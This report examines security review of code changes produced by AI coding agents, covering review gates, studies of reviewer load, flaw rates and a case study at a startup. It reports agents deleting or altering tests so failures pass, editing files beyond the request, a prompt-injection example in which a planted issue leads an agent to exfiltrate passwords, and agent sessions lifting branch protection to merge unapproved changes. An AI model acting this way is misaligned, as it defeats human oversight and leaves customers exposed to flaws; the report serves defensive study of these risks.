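# Security review of code changes made many times a day by AI coding agents

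## Code changes, releases and the checks between them

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. Review catches bugs and also serves as a security control. Companies that have to explain how they keep faulty or malicious code away from their customers often answer that a second person approves every change. That answer dates from when people typed the code and a reviewer could more or less keep up with an author.

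An AI coding agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. It can read and write files, execute commands and run tests, and it continues until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition (Monperrus, 2026, *The End of Code Review*). Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, according to the company's own count, as reported in Willison (2026), *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. The team behind its agent Claude Code has handed most of the reading of code changes to machines, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's account of its review process. Under these conditions, what an approval still proves depends on when it is given and what other checks the change goes through.

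### The path of one change

Suppose a web shop lets business customers download their past orders, but the download fails for customers with very long order histories. Someone reports the problem as an issue (an entry in the team's list of work), and a developer tells an agent to fix it.

The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code where its edits affect nobody else. Each time it saves its work there, it creates a revision, which is one exact version of the code. Each revision has a hash, a string computed from its contents that changes if even one character changes. How far the agent can go at this stage depends on the harness, the term *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) uses for the surroundings that give a model access to code and tools, limit its permissions, log its actions and set the points where a person must agree. On the Claude Code team, the agent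 runs the tests and the build itself, and another agent that has not seen the first one's work then reads the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. These checks save time, but they are advisory unless the harness enforces them.

Next the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change, with a page that collects reviews and check results. (A "change" here means one unit of edited code that someone submits for merging, usually through a pull request.) *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows in most organisations. Reviewers approve the pull request, reject it or ask for revisions. If they ask for revisions, the author pushes new commits to the same branch, and these appear in the open pull request automatically.

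Most teams put their gates here. A gate is a point that a change cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. Some of these conditions are required checks, which are automated tests or scans that must pass. A continuous integration (CI) service runs them whenever new code arrives. They typically include a build, the test suite and some static analysis, which examines code for flaws without running it. The other usual condition is approval. Many organisations insist on separation of duties, meaning that nobody may both make a change and approve it. For sensitive files, they also name a code owner, a person or group who must approve any change to those files.

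The approver no longer has to be a person. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an Anthropic product, in beta, in which an agent approves routine changes under a policy file kept in the team's repository. The policy can reserve other changes for people. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic recommends most customers start in an observe-only mode and warns that the service may miss security vulnerabilities.

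Once a change passes the gate, merging adds it to the shared main version of the code. Busy teams put a merge queue before this step. The Claude Code team's queue applies the change to the newest main version and reruns all the checks, because two pull requests can each pass the checks alone but break the program when combined.

The next step is the build, which turns source code into installable software, often pulling in libraries that other people wrote. A team can attach provenance to the result, a verifiable record of who or what produced the software and how. The team can also add a gate at this step. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes release engineers, separate from the developers, who rebuilt the software from source, rechecked the developers' tests and sent back whatever had problems.

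A release makes a version available to users. On a server, this happens through deployment, which installs the new version on the machines that run it. The time between merge and release varies widely. Engineers at Instagram wrote that they deployed their backend 30 to 50 times a day, whenever somebody committed to the main version, in most cases with no human involvement, so the merge gate was in effect the release gate. Some banks, by contrast, ran software from the currency-trading firm OANDA on their own servers and refused continuous updates. Many firms release in steps. In a canary release, a small share of users or machines, say 1%, gets the new version first, and the team raises the share only while nothing goes wrong.

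### Gates and continuous verification

A gate decides once. It opens or stays shut for one revision at one moment, on the evidence available then. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, pictures the whole path as a ladder of gates on which a change gathers evidence, and proposes counting a change as finished output only when it has crossed the gates for review, testing, security, deployment and operation. (Bhati presents the ladder as a framework for thinking, and says that it is no industry standard.)

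Continuous verification is checking that keeps running on the code and the live system, whether or not a release is pending. The same tool can serve as both a required check and continuous verification. For example, the web shop can require a clean scan for vulnerable libraries before merging the order-download change, and also run that scan every night on everything it has already merged. Suppose the change added a file-compression library, and researchers published a vulnerability in that library three weeks later. The required check correctly passed the change, because the vulnerability wasn't known at the time, so only the nightly scan could find it.

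The drawback is that it finds problems in software people are already using, so it is of little use unless the team can then undo or fix the change. Savor and colleagues list the usual options: return to the previous version, quickly release a corrected one, switch the feature off by configuration, or, for minor problems, file a bug report for later. The Claude Code team puts most new behaviour behind flags, which can turn a feature off without a new deployment. These responses work better for crashes than for security holes, because restoring the software does nothing about data that an attacker has already copied.

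Canary releases combine the two methods. Monitoring runs continuously, and each expansion to more users is gated, so bad monitoring results can stop it.

### Security review and general review

Monperrus lists four purposes of general code review: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, spreading knowledge through the team, and keeping everyone aware of changes to the code. Security is on that list only because a vulnerability is a kind of defect. Older measurements collected by Kamalı and colleagues suggest that defects get a minority of reviewers' attention. At Microsoft, 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. In two open-source projects, three quarters of the edits that came out of review concerned maintainability, such as naming and readability, and a quarter concerned what the program did.

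A security reviewer instead asks what someone who means harm could do with the code. The repaired order download may work for every customer who uses it as intended and still let anyone download a stranger's orders by changing the account number in the web address. A reviewer who checks only that long histories now download will miss this and approve the change. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to know who can reach the code, what they may see and which inputs they control, and much of that is not in the diff.

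Some teams therefore separate security review from general code review. The Claude Code team runs an automated security review alongside its automated bug review, and an unresolved finding from either one blocks the merge. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* recommends a ten-minute routine with a separate minute for security boundaries, but only when the change handles untrusted input or touches a workflow that calls a language model. An earlier step, tracing the most critical path through the code, also covers permission checks. An approval looks the same on the pull request page whichever kind of review the approver did.

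### How an agent's change can do harm

The agent may simply make a mistake. GitHub warns that code can compile and pass every test but still be wrong, for example because it lacks a permission check on a path that no test covers. In the web shop, the agent might write a faster routine for customers with long histories and leave out the old routine's check that the person making the request owns the account.

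Agents read a lot of text written by other people, so an outsider can also plant instructions that the model may obey. This is called prompt injection. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, describes a typical case. An attacker opens an issue containing hidden instructions, a developer asks the agent to fix the issue, and the agent obeys the instructions. The bug report about failing downloads could have contained an invisible request to add one line to an installation script so that it sends the company's passwords to somebody else's server.

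Finally, an agent may act beyond its task with no attacker involved. If its change keeps failing a test, it may delete the test instead of fixing the code. GitHub says some agents do this, skip a checking step, or alter the test command so that a failure counts as a pass. OWASP adds that agents routinely edit files outside the request, such as CI configuration and unrelated tests, and that reviewers focused on the requested change miss these edits. It calls this the most common way that review fails with coding agents, but gives no figures.

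These problems take different methods to catch. A reviewer who reads the download routine more closely may well find the missing permission check, but won't find a deleted test in a file they never opened. If an edit results from a planted instruction, someone may have worked to make it look harmless.

### From inspection meetings to daily deployment

Early code review was much more formal than a pull request. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described the method he had developed at IBM. About four people with fixed roles met for no more than two hours at a time and covered roughly 150 lines of code an hour. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, had to make sure the author had resolved every problem before the code moved on. In one program at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code caught 82% of all errors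 found, including those found during six months of use. Teams dropped the meetings first. Studies in the 1990s, which Kamalı and colleagues review, showed that people found most defects while preparing alone. Open-source projects reviewed patches by email, and after GitHub launched in 2008, the pull request moved the same exchange onto a web page. Releases sped up over the same years. In 2009, the pace at the photo site Flickr was notable enough to be the subject of a conference talk, Allspaw and Hammond's *10 deploys per day*. Two years later the marketplace Etsy reported more than 11,000 deployments in a year, according to Savor and colleagues. Code review remained common at firms that deployed this way, where changes were small and people still wrote them.

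### Six assumptions behind a passed gate

Fagan's moderator personally ensured many things that a pull request leaves to chance. Today a reviewer approves a revision with a click, and whether that approval is evidence of security depends on facts the click does not record. Monperrus identifies one of them, the tacit assumption that people write the code and other people check it independently, and argues that it no longer holds once an agent is the author. His position paper draws on existing studies and reports no new one. Following a change from task to release reveals six conditions that must hold for an approval to count as evidence. Even when all six hold, the approval is not proof, because a careful reviewer can still overlook a vulnerability.

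1. A competent reviewer has time to examine each change. Competent here means able to judge security, which is a rarer skill than being able to judge code. Without the skill or the time, an approval shows only that somebody was willing to click.

2. The reviewer is not the author and makes the decision. Both halves matter. A second person who passes along a verdict from the author, or from a tool that shares the author's blind spots, adds a name to the record and very little information.

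3. What the reviewer approved is what ships. An approval concerns one revision. If a later commit, a build step or a freshly downloaded library alters the product afterwards, users receive code that nobody approved.

4. The author cannot alter the checks. Tests, scanner settings and the files that tell the CI service what to run often sit in the same repository as the program. A passing result means something only if the author could not have obtained it by lowering the bar.

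5. A reviewer can judge a change apart from other changes. One pull request might add an administrator's page that is safe because the page is switched off, and another might switch on every page of that type. Each is reasonable to approve alone.

6. An assessment stays valid until the next one. The code may sit untouched while an attacker discovers a new technique, or a colleague opens an internal system to the public. The old approval remains on the page, and whoever relies on it is assuming that nothing relevant has happened since.

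## How many changes people can review

The first assumption behind a passed gate is that a competent reviewer has time to examine each change, which arithmetic can partly check. Fagan's inspection teams covered about 150 lines of code an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 23 hours to read 100 changes of 35 lines each, so three people could read them in a working day. Reading 310 changes of 61 lines each would take 126 hours, or a working day for sixteen people. These numbers mirror growth at one software company, where the volume of changes roughly tripled between early 2025 and April 2026 and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. If Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day were also 61 lines long, Anthropic would need about 1,500 people reading full time.

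Few teams read code that slowly today, and many lines don't need to be read that way. But when the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers, people have to skip some changes, read faster or let the queue grow. All three seem to have happened at the company those numbers come from.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's pull request history and logs of AI tool use, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

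To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change. Without this subtraction, anything that raised everyone's output, such as a deadline, would look like an effect of AI. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started at different times. The analysis included the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, of whom 451 took up AI tools and 113 never did.

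A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, it had reached about 1.5 times its earlier level in the researchers' preferred estimate. Two stricter comparisons put the average effect nearer 15% and could not rule out zero effect at the usual confidence level. The size of AI's effect is therefore uncertain, but the rise in volume was counted directly, and reviewers had to deal with it whatever the cause.

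Unlike the estimate of AI's effect, the figures on review are simple company-wide trends, and the study's design does not show that AI caused them. Total volume reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing reached 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to about 21%. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%.

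People reviewed more pull requests even as the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89, and 11 got no human review. By the end, each 100 had grown to 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and about 99 got no human review. The number people reviewed more than doubled, but the number no person had reviewed grew about ninefold.

Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while the same person's silent approvals roughly doubled. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading that found nothing or was just a click. But if reviewers had read twice as many changes with the same care, they would probably have found more to comment on.

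Among pull requests that received a substantive human review, the slowest tenth had once taken about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold also rose, peaking near 114 hours, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because a smaller share of its changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

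### Why flat revert rates say little about security

None of this visibly broke the software. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble, so lax review should produce more reverts. The researchers found that the share of reverts among all pull requests fell slightly across the company and did not rise for individual developers after they took up AI. They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Bug fixes followed such changes more often, but so did new features, and the difference between the two within seven days was 0.3 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

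This is real evidence against a collapse in quality, but the researchers claim no more than that. They note that the company may have attached its AI label to safer changes, that a growing number of changes dilutes the share of reverts, and that neither measure captures defects, incidents or poor maintainability.

Their list does not name security flaws, but the gap is probably widest for them. Developers revert a change when somebody notices that it broke something. In the web shop, the missing ownership check breaks nothing that customers would notice, so nobody has a reason to revert the change until an attacker, a researcher or a later scan finds the flaw. That may take years, and this study ended ten months after the company set its target. Flat revert rates are therefore very weak evidence about vulnerabilities, even though they are decent evidence about crashes.

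### Other teams under load

The company is an unusually keen adopter of AI and does not cap its spending on it, so He and colleagues regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound. Developers elsewhere also report difficulty keeping up with review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Most (69%, or 140 of 202) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, yet 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. About 55% had trouble reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

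These survey answers have several weaknesses. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, did not seek a representative sample, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many of them because they were duplicates or rushed. People also tend to overstate their own diligence.

Reviewers who distrust AI code do not seem to scrutinize it much more. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who mostly reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones but described a largely similar range of checks for both.

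It is unclear whether an agent's change takes more effort to review than a colleague's. According to the summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review on AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds when it compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, but the AI-written changes received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Any extra effort per change looks modest next to a tripling of the number of changes.

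### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects keep their review history in public, so researchers can study much larger samples. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined GitHub repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no trace of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

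The exception was 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of what these accounts submitted in early 2024, but less than 30% later. Among repositories active throughout, the later median was 40%, so part of the fall comes from new projects joining the sample. The researchers selected the accounts by volume alone, regardless of whether AI wrote the code.

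By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Multiplying comment rate by code output suggests that the total number of comments hardly changed while the amount of code nearly tripled. This calculation is rough because the two figures describe somewhat different groups, but it fits the reviewers in He and colleagues' company, who kept commenting in about three reviews a month whatever their load. Bodkin and colleagues use the decline to argue for audits they designed, so they have an interest in showing it. They also acknowledge that their traces detect only some of the AI use.

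In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, limiting their sample to repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and 15.9% visibly involved a person. These figures may undercount human review, because the data could not distinguish silent approvals from no review and the researchers counted both as no review. Counted the same way, the share of pull requests without human review at He and colleagues' company would have been about 61% at the start and 79% by the end.

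The comparison within repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people is more telling. In those repositories, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those written by people. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. An auditor who counts comments as evidence of oversight would include some of these instructions.

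Some evidence points the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, retrieved the full pull request histories of a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. Maintainers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then decided to review it. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. The next section discusses that question.

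The studies give little reason to think that reviewers skip a change because AI wrote it. Within the same repository, or for the same author in the same month, AI-written changes get some form of human review about as often as others. The share of changes reviewed falls where each reviewer has more of them to handle, as it did for the bulk accounts and at He and colleagues' company. A team that adopts agents without producing more changes might see no such drop, though few teams adopt agents without wanting to produce more.

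### What reviewers find when they have time

The assumption requires a reviewer who is competent as well as unhurried, and competence in security is hard to find. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites OWASP's view that secure code review is probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early in development. It also cites researchers who warn that such review may be impractical because finding one vulnerability can take several reviewers, which is more than a gate requiring one approval guarantees.

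Researchers can measure detection directly by planting flaws in code and asking developers to find them. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues did this with a web application called Anchor CMS in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). Other researchers have examined review comments from real projects, including the browser project Chromium. These studies generally show that developers recognise some familiar kinds of flaw, such as cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers, but find relatively few of the security problems in the code they review.

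In a later experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation* (2021), 146 participants, more than four fifths of them software developers, reviewed code online that failed to check its input properly. They then answered a survey and reviewed the code again after a prompt about the vulnerability. Participants found the flaw much more often when the code made a textbook attack visible, and the prompt also helped. But when no textbook attack was visible, many participants could not find the flaw even after the prompt.

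Reviewers miss security problems partly because they aren't looking for them and partly because they don't recognise unfamiliar ones. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the first cause in *Less is More* with 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability of detection eightfold. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and the flaws in it.

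If the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find the flaws, reviewers without it found them at most one time in eight, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the eightfold figure is a ratio of odds, as results of this type often are, the detection rate without the instruction may have been higher. In either case, a general review is much weaker evidence of security than a security review. Adding the instruction appears to take little effort, since it is only one sentence, but the effect will probably be smaller in daily work. Participants read the sentence once, for one task, while an employee would see it on every pull request for years.

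These experiments may overstate or understate the share of flaws that a working team would catch. The participants had no release deadline and no other changes waiting for review, which probably made them more careful than a busy reviewer. But they did not know the program, as a regular reviewer would. The share that any given team catches remains a guess, though it probably falls when the reviewers' workload doubles.

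### How often agents' changes carry flaws

The harm from missed reviews depends on how many of the changes were dangerous. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started from the same 33,596 pull requests as Duma and colleagues, all by agents from 2025 or earlier. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 675 that concerned security. They ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on the code before and after each change and kept only the new alerts. Semgrep raised at least one new alert for 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%).

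An alert marks only a possible vulnerability. More than a third of the alerts concerned inefficient regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns that certain inputs can make extremely slow. This matters mainly when an outsider controls the input. The tool also misses some flaws, and pattern matching often overlooks the kind where a download routine lacks a permission check. These 675 are also not typical, because a change to login code can go wrong in more ways than a change to a help page.

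Summed across agents, Rabbi and colleagues' figures show that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) carried a new alert, compared with 29 of the 219 that maintainers rejected (13.2%). If reviewers had been filtering out this type of flaw, the rate should have been much higher among the rejected pull requests. Many of the rejections had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests.

Reviewers seem to take security-related changes by agents seriously. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the same dataset with different keywords, checked the results manually, and counted 1,293 security-related pull requests. Maintainers merged these less often than other agent changes and took longer over them, which the researchers interpreted as closer scrutiny. According to Rabbi and colleagues' numbers, that scrutiny did not keep out flaws that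 a scanner can detect.

The rate is probably much lower for less sensitive changes. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.53% of agents' silent pull requests, those that went through without discussion, caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities in the project. The other 1.5% or so raised or lowered the number. A pull request that fixes one vulnerability and adds another counts as no change, so the share that introduced a vulnerability could be higher than 1.5%.

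*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two larger figures. In an analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools on GitHub, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness, and in a test of AI-written code samples, 45% failed security checks. The 45% figure comes from Veracode, which sells code security testing and benefits when customers worry about their code. Neither figure is a rate per change, because a file can accumulate weaknesses over many changes and the test samples did not go through pull requests.

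The nearest baseline for human code is an old one, *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014), which covers 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects. The researchers identified 413 vulnerable changes among them, or about 0.15%. The true share must have been higher, because the count leaves out vulnerabilities that their search missed. This figure can't be compared directly with the 15.4% for agents, because it counts what a search of review requests found, while the 15.4% counts raw scanner alerts on security-related work. The roughly hundredfold gap between them does show how wide the plausible range is.

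### An illustrative count of escaped flaws

A simple formula ties these quantities together. The expected number of flawed changes that get past review each day is

changes per day × share flawed × (1 − share reviewed × share of flaws caught in review)

Suppose, for illustration, that a team merges 100 changes a day and 2% of them carry a security flaw. People review 89% of the changes and catch half of the flaws in those they review, and there is no other check. Of the two flawed changes a day, reviewers catch 0.9 on average and about 1.1 escape. If the team grows as He and colleagues' company did, to 310 changes a day with 68% reviewed, there are 6.2 flawed changes a day. Reviewers catch 2.1 of them, more than twice as many as before, but about 4.1 escape.

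Only the volumes and the review coverage are based on measured proportions. The 2% is between the rates above, and the 50% is generous if reviewers are not told to look for security problems. Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Illustrative case | Changes per day | Share flawed | Share reviewed | Share caught in review | Flaws escaping per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
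| Starting point | 100 | 2% | 89% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Only coverage falls | 100 | 2% | 68% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Only volume rises | 310 | 2% | 89% | 50% | 3.4 |
| Both | 310 | 2% | 68% | 50% | 4.1 |
| Both, but reviewers catch less | 310 | 2% | 68% | 25% | 5.1 |
| Both, but reviewers catch more | 310 | 2% | 68% | 90% | 2.4 |
| Higher volume, every change reviewed | 310 | 2% | 100% | 50% | 3.1 |
| Both, with fewer flawed changes | 310 | 0.5% | 68% | 50% | 1.0 |
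| Both, with many flawed changes | 310 | 15% | 68% | 50% | 30.7 |

The growth in the number of changes alone multiplies the escaped flaws by 3.1, while the drop in coverage adds only about a fifth. If a manager responded to He and colleagues' findings by restoring human review to 100%, escaped flaws would fall from 4.1 a day to 3.1, still nearly three times the original 1.1. To get back to 1.1, reviewers would have to read every change and catch 82% of the flaws, and nothing in the experiments suggests that ordinary reviewers can do that. At 68% coverage, even perfect reviewers would let through about two flaws a day, all of them in changes that nobody opened.

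The number of flaws that escape review each day, as opposed to the increase in that number, depends most on the share of changes that are flawed. Volume affects the result in the same way, but a team can count its changes, whereas its flaw rate could plausibly be 0.5% or, if most of its work touches sensitive code, closer to 15%. At 0.5%, one flaw escapes a day; at 15%, about thirty do. The flaw rate is also the input that a team can improve without asking anybody to read faster. At 310 changes a day and 68% coverage, cutting it from 2% to about 0.54% returns the number of escaped flaws to its starting level.

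Two of the simplifications probably make the count too low. The formula treats all changes as equally risky, but the company's median change grew from 35 lines to 61. If the chance of a flaw grows in proportion to length, it rises from 2% to about 3.5%, and the daily count rises to about 7. The formula also keeps the catch rate at 50% even though the load per reviewer has doubled. A third simplification, that people choose which changes to review at random, could make the count too high. The count would be far lower for a team that sends its reviewers to the riskiest 68% of changes.

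## Whether the approver and the checks are independent of the author

Agarwal and colleagues found that for many agents' pull requests, only the developer who assigned the work reviewed the change. Whether that developer is independent depends on what the review is meant to prevent. The developer did not write the code and can catch the agent's mistakes, but a misunderstanding in the developer's own instructions will look correct to them. Separation of duties is also meant to stop one employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's password, from putting malicious code into a product alone. Review by the assigning developer does not prevent this, because the same person can tell the agent what to write and then approve the result.

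When someone asks GitHub's own coding agent for a change, that person's approval does not count toward the required reviews, according to a GitHub rule cited in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). The rule works only if GitHub can identify both the change as an agent's work and the person who requested it, which it cannot do when the agent works through a developer's own account.

### What an approval records

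An approval on GitHub records an account, a revision, a verdict and a time. Anyone who treats it as proof of independent review is relying on four separate facts:

- Which account acted. GitHub records this.
- Who or what was using the account. It may have been the owner or an agent that the owner had started, and GitHub records both in the same way.
- Who decided. An agent may submit an approval for a person who has read the change and accepted it, or a person may click because an agent recommended it.
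- Which revision the reviewer examined. GitHub records the hash that the approval names, but not whether anyone read that revision.

Suppose the web shop's senior developer is at lunch while one of her agents reviews the order-download fix and approves it from her account. The approval record is the same as if she had reviewed the change herself.

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to offer non-author approvals as evidence that it controls changes to its product. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session kept the task list and merged finished changes, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. All of them used Manji's GitHub account,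 which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection settings. The company's two other engineers ran agents under their own accounts.

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged into the product's repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them to agents, 229 through explicit markers and 428 because the lead's account had opened them. Saved transcripts of the agent sessions support linking those 428 to agents. Manji could check 342 of them, and an agent session had issued the command that opened the pull request in 330 cases.

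From 3 October, the company kept its gate on continuously. The gate required an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass on one required check. All 263 merges into the main version, not counting those by a bot that updates libraries, met both requirements. For 71 of the 263 (27%), the only approval was one that an agent session had submitted through the lead's account. After the team began working under the rule on 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests that colleagues had opened, and an agent session submitted every one of those approvals. Most of the approval commands ran a script that approved the change if every check on its latest revision had passed.

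In some of the 71 merges, the approval passed on a decision Manji had made, and in others Manji left the decision to the session. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart. In 57 of the 71, the change carried a marker showing that an agent on the engineer's side had worked on it. An agent also submitted the approval, but GitHub's record shows one person checking another's work. Both agents were running Claude Code, so they may well have had the same blind spots. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

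The other 192 merges were approved from the two engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from their machines and could not check who had submitted those approvals. One engineer said that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked the findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". A person still makes the decision under this arrangement, but mostly checks what the agents found and can easily miss a flaw that they missed.

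The same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both approvals as unconditional, and the lead's account merged both pull requests without the fix.

### Recomputing the gate from the records

Manji used GitHub's records to recalculate whether each merge had met the two conditions, rather than trusting GitHub to have enforced them. Manji calls the two conditions together the core gate property. The calculation for a pull request that merged at time t, and whose last revision has the hash h, goes as follows.

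1. Collect every approval that an account other than the author's submitted before t. Leave out approvals that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced with another verdict.
2. If at least one of these approvals names h, the change counts as approved.
3. Collect every run of the required check on h that started before t. If there is none, the change counts as unchecked.
4. Otherwise take the run that started last. If it succeeded and finished before t, the change counts as checked.
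5. The property holds if the change was both approved and checked.

The calculation retrieves every attempt at the check because GitHub returns only the latest by default, and a re-run could hide an earlier result. However, a check that fails and then passes on a second try before the merge still satisfies the rule, which is a practical concern when tests are unreliable. One Bashi engineer found a test that failed three times out of five on a local machine while the CI service reported a pass.

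| Period and branches | Merges | Approval names merged revision | Check passed on merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| 3 to 16 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| 3 to 16 October, main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

In the first period, administrator accounts, including the lead's, could merge without an approval. With enforcement on, a protected branch should score 100% automatically, so the calculation is mostly useful for finding merges that bypassed enforcement. It took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub to cover all 786 pull requests, few enough to repeat every day.

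It does not cover what the required check contained or whether the branch was up to date with the main version, though people might expect a gate to cover both. It also cannot distinguish the 71 merges from the rest, because its first step compares accounts.

### Merges that escaped the gate

The exceptions at Bashi AI came about in three ways, and agents carried out each of them.

Some merges went through while protection was off. On 25 September, an agent session extended the approval rule to administrators at 12:59. Another session lifted it at 14:03, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and restored it at 16:19. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and put the setting back ten seconds later. From 30 September, during what the team had logged as an emergency security repair, scripts lifted enforcement before each merge and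 restored it straight afterwards, so the settings page showed protection switched on between merges. In the five days up to 2 October, 18 merges lacked the core gate property. Fourteen were approved only after the merge, and four were never approved.

Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. The transcripts cannot show whether a person asked for each one, and the emergency was a recorded exception. Even so, the login that let an agent approve changes also let it suspend the rule requiring approval.

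Other merges went through because a script read the wrong result. On 1 October, after a re-run of a failed job, the merge script checked the pull request's combined status instead of the required check, treated everything as passed, and merged four pull requests. The team's change log listed them as green, but three had a failed run on record and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. Protection was off, so nothing else blocked the merges. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main version, so these four changes may not have caused the failure.

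The last group went into branches that the gate did not cover. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each starting from the branch of the one below it. On 14 October, one engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, and an agent then merged the upper seven with a single command in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so by the time the command merged that pull request, its approval was for an outdated revision. For six of the seven, checks on the new revision started 8 to 11 minutes after the merge, and all passed.

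The gate did work at the bottom of the stack, where the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files entered the main version. GitHub dismissed the old approval because the revision had changed, the engineer approved the new one, and the required check passed before the merge. Manji considers this a reasonable design, since the company had chosen to gate only what enters the main version or production. But the final approval came 34 minutes after the seventh merge, while Fagan's inspectors would have needed almost nine hours for 1,325 lines. The engineer had seen the parts before, but no record shows how closely the engineer read them either time.

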